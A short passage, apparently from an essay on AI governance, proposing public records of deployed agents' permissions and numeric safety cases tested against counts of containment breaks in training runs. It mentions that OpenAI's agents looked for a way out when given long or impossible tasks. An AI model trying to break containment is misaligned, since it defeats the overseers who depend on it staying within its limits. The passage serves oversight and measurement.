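Records of permissions would show who is right about buyers. If companies logged what each deployed agent could access, and an independent body published the totals every year, anyone could see whether access was widening and whether the same model caused more incidents with wide permissions than with narrow ones. If permissions stayed narrow for years in competitive industries, that would be strong evidence for the optimists' view.

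Safety cases could be tested in a similar way if they contained numbers. Suppose a developer claims that at most one training run in 10,000 will break containment, and then carries out 30,000 runs. If the claim is true, there should be about three breaks or fewer on average. If there were ten or more, the developer would have to give up the claim and find out what was missing from the argument, because a true claim would lead to that many breaks in only about one in 900 sets of 30,000 runs. The runs would need to include long and impossible tasks, because OpenAI's agents looked for a way out under those conditions.
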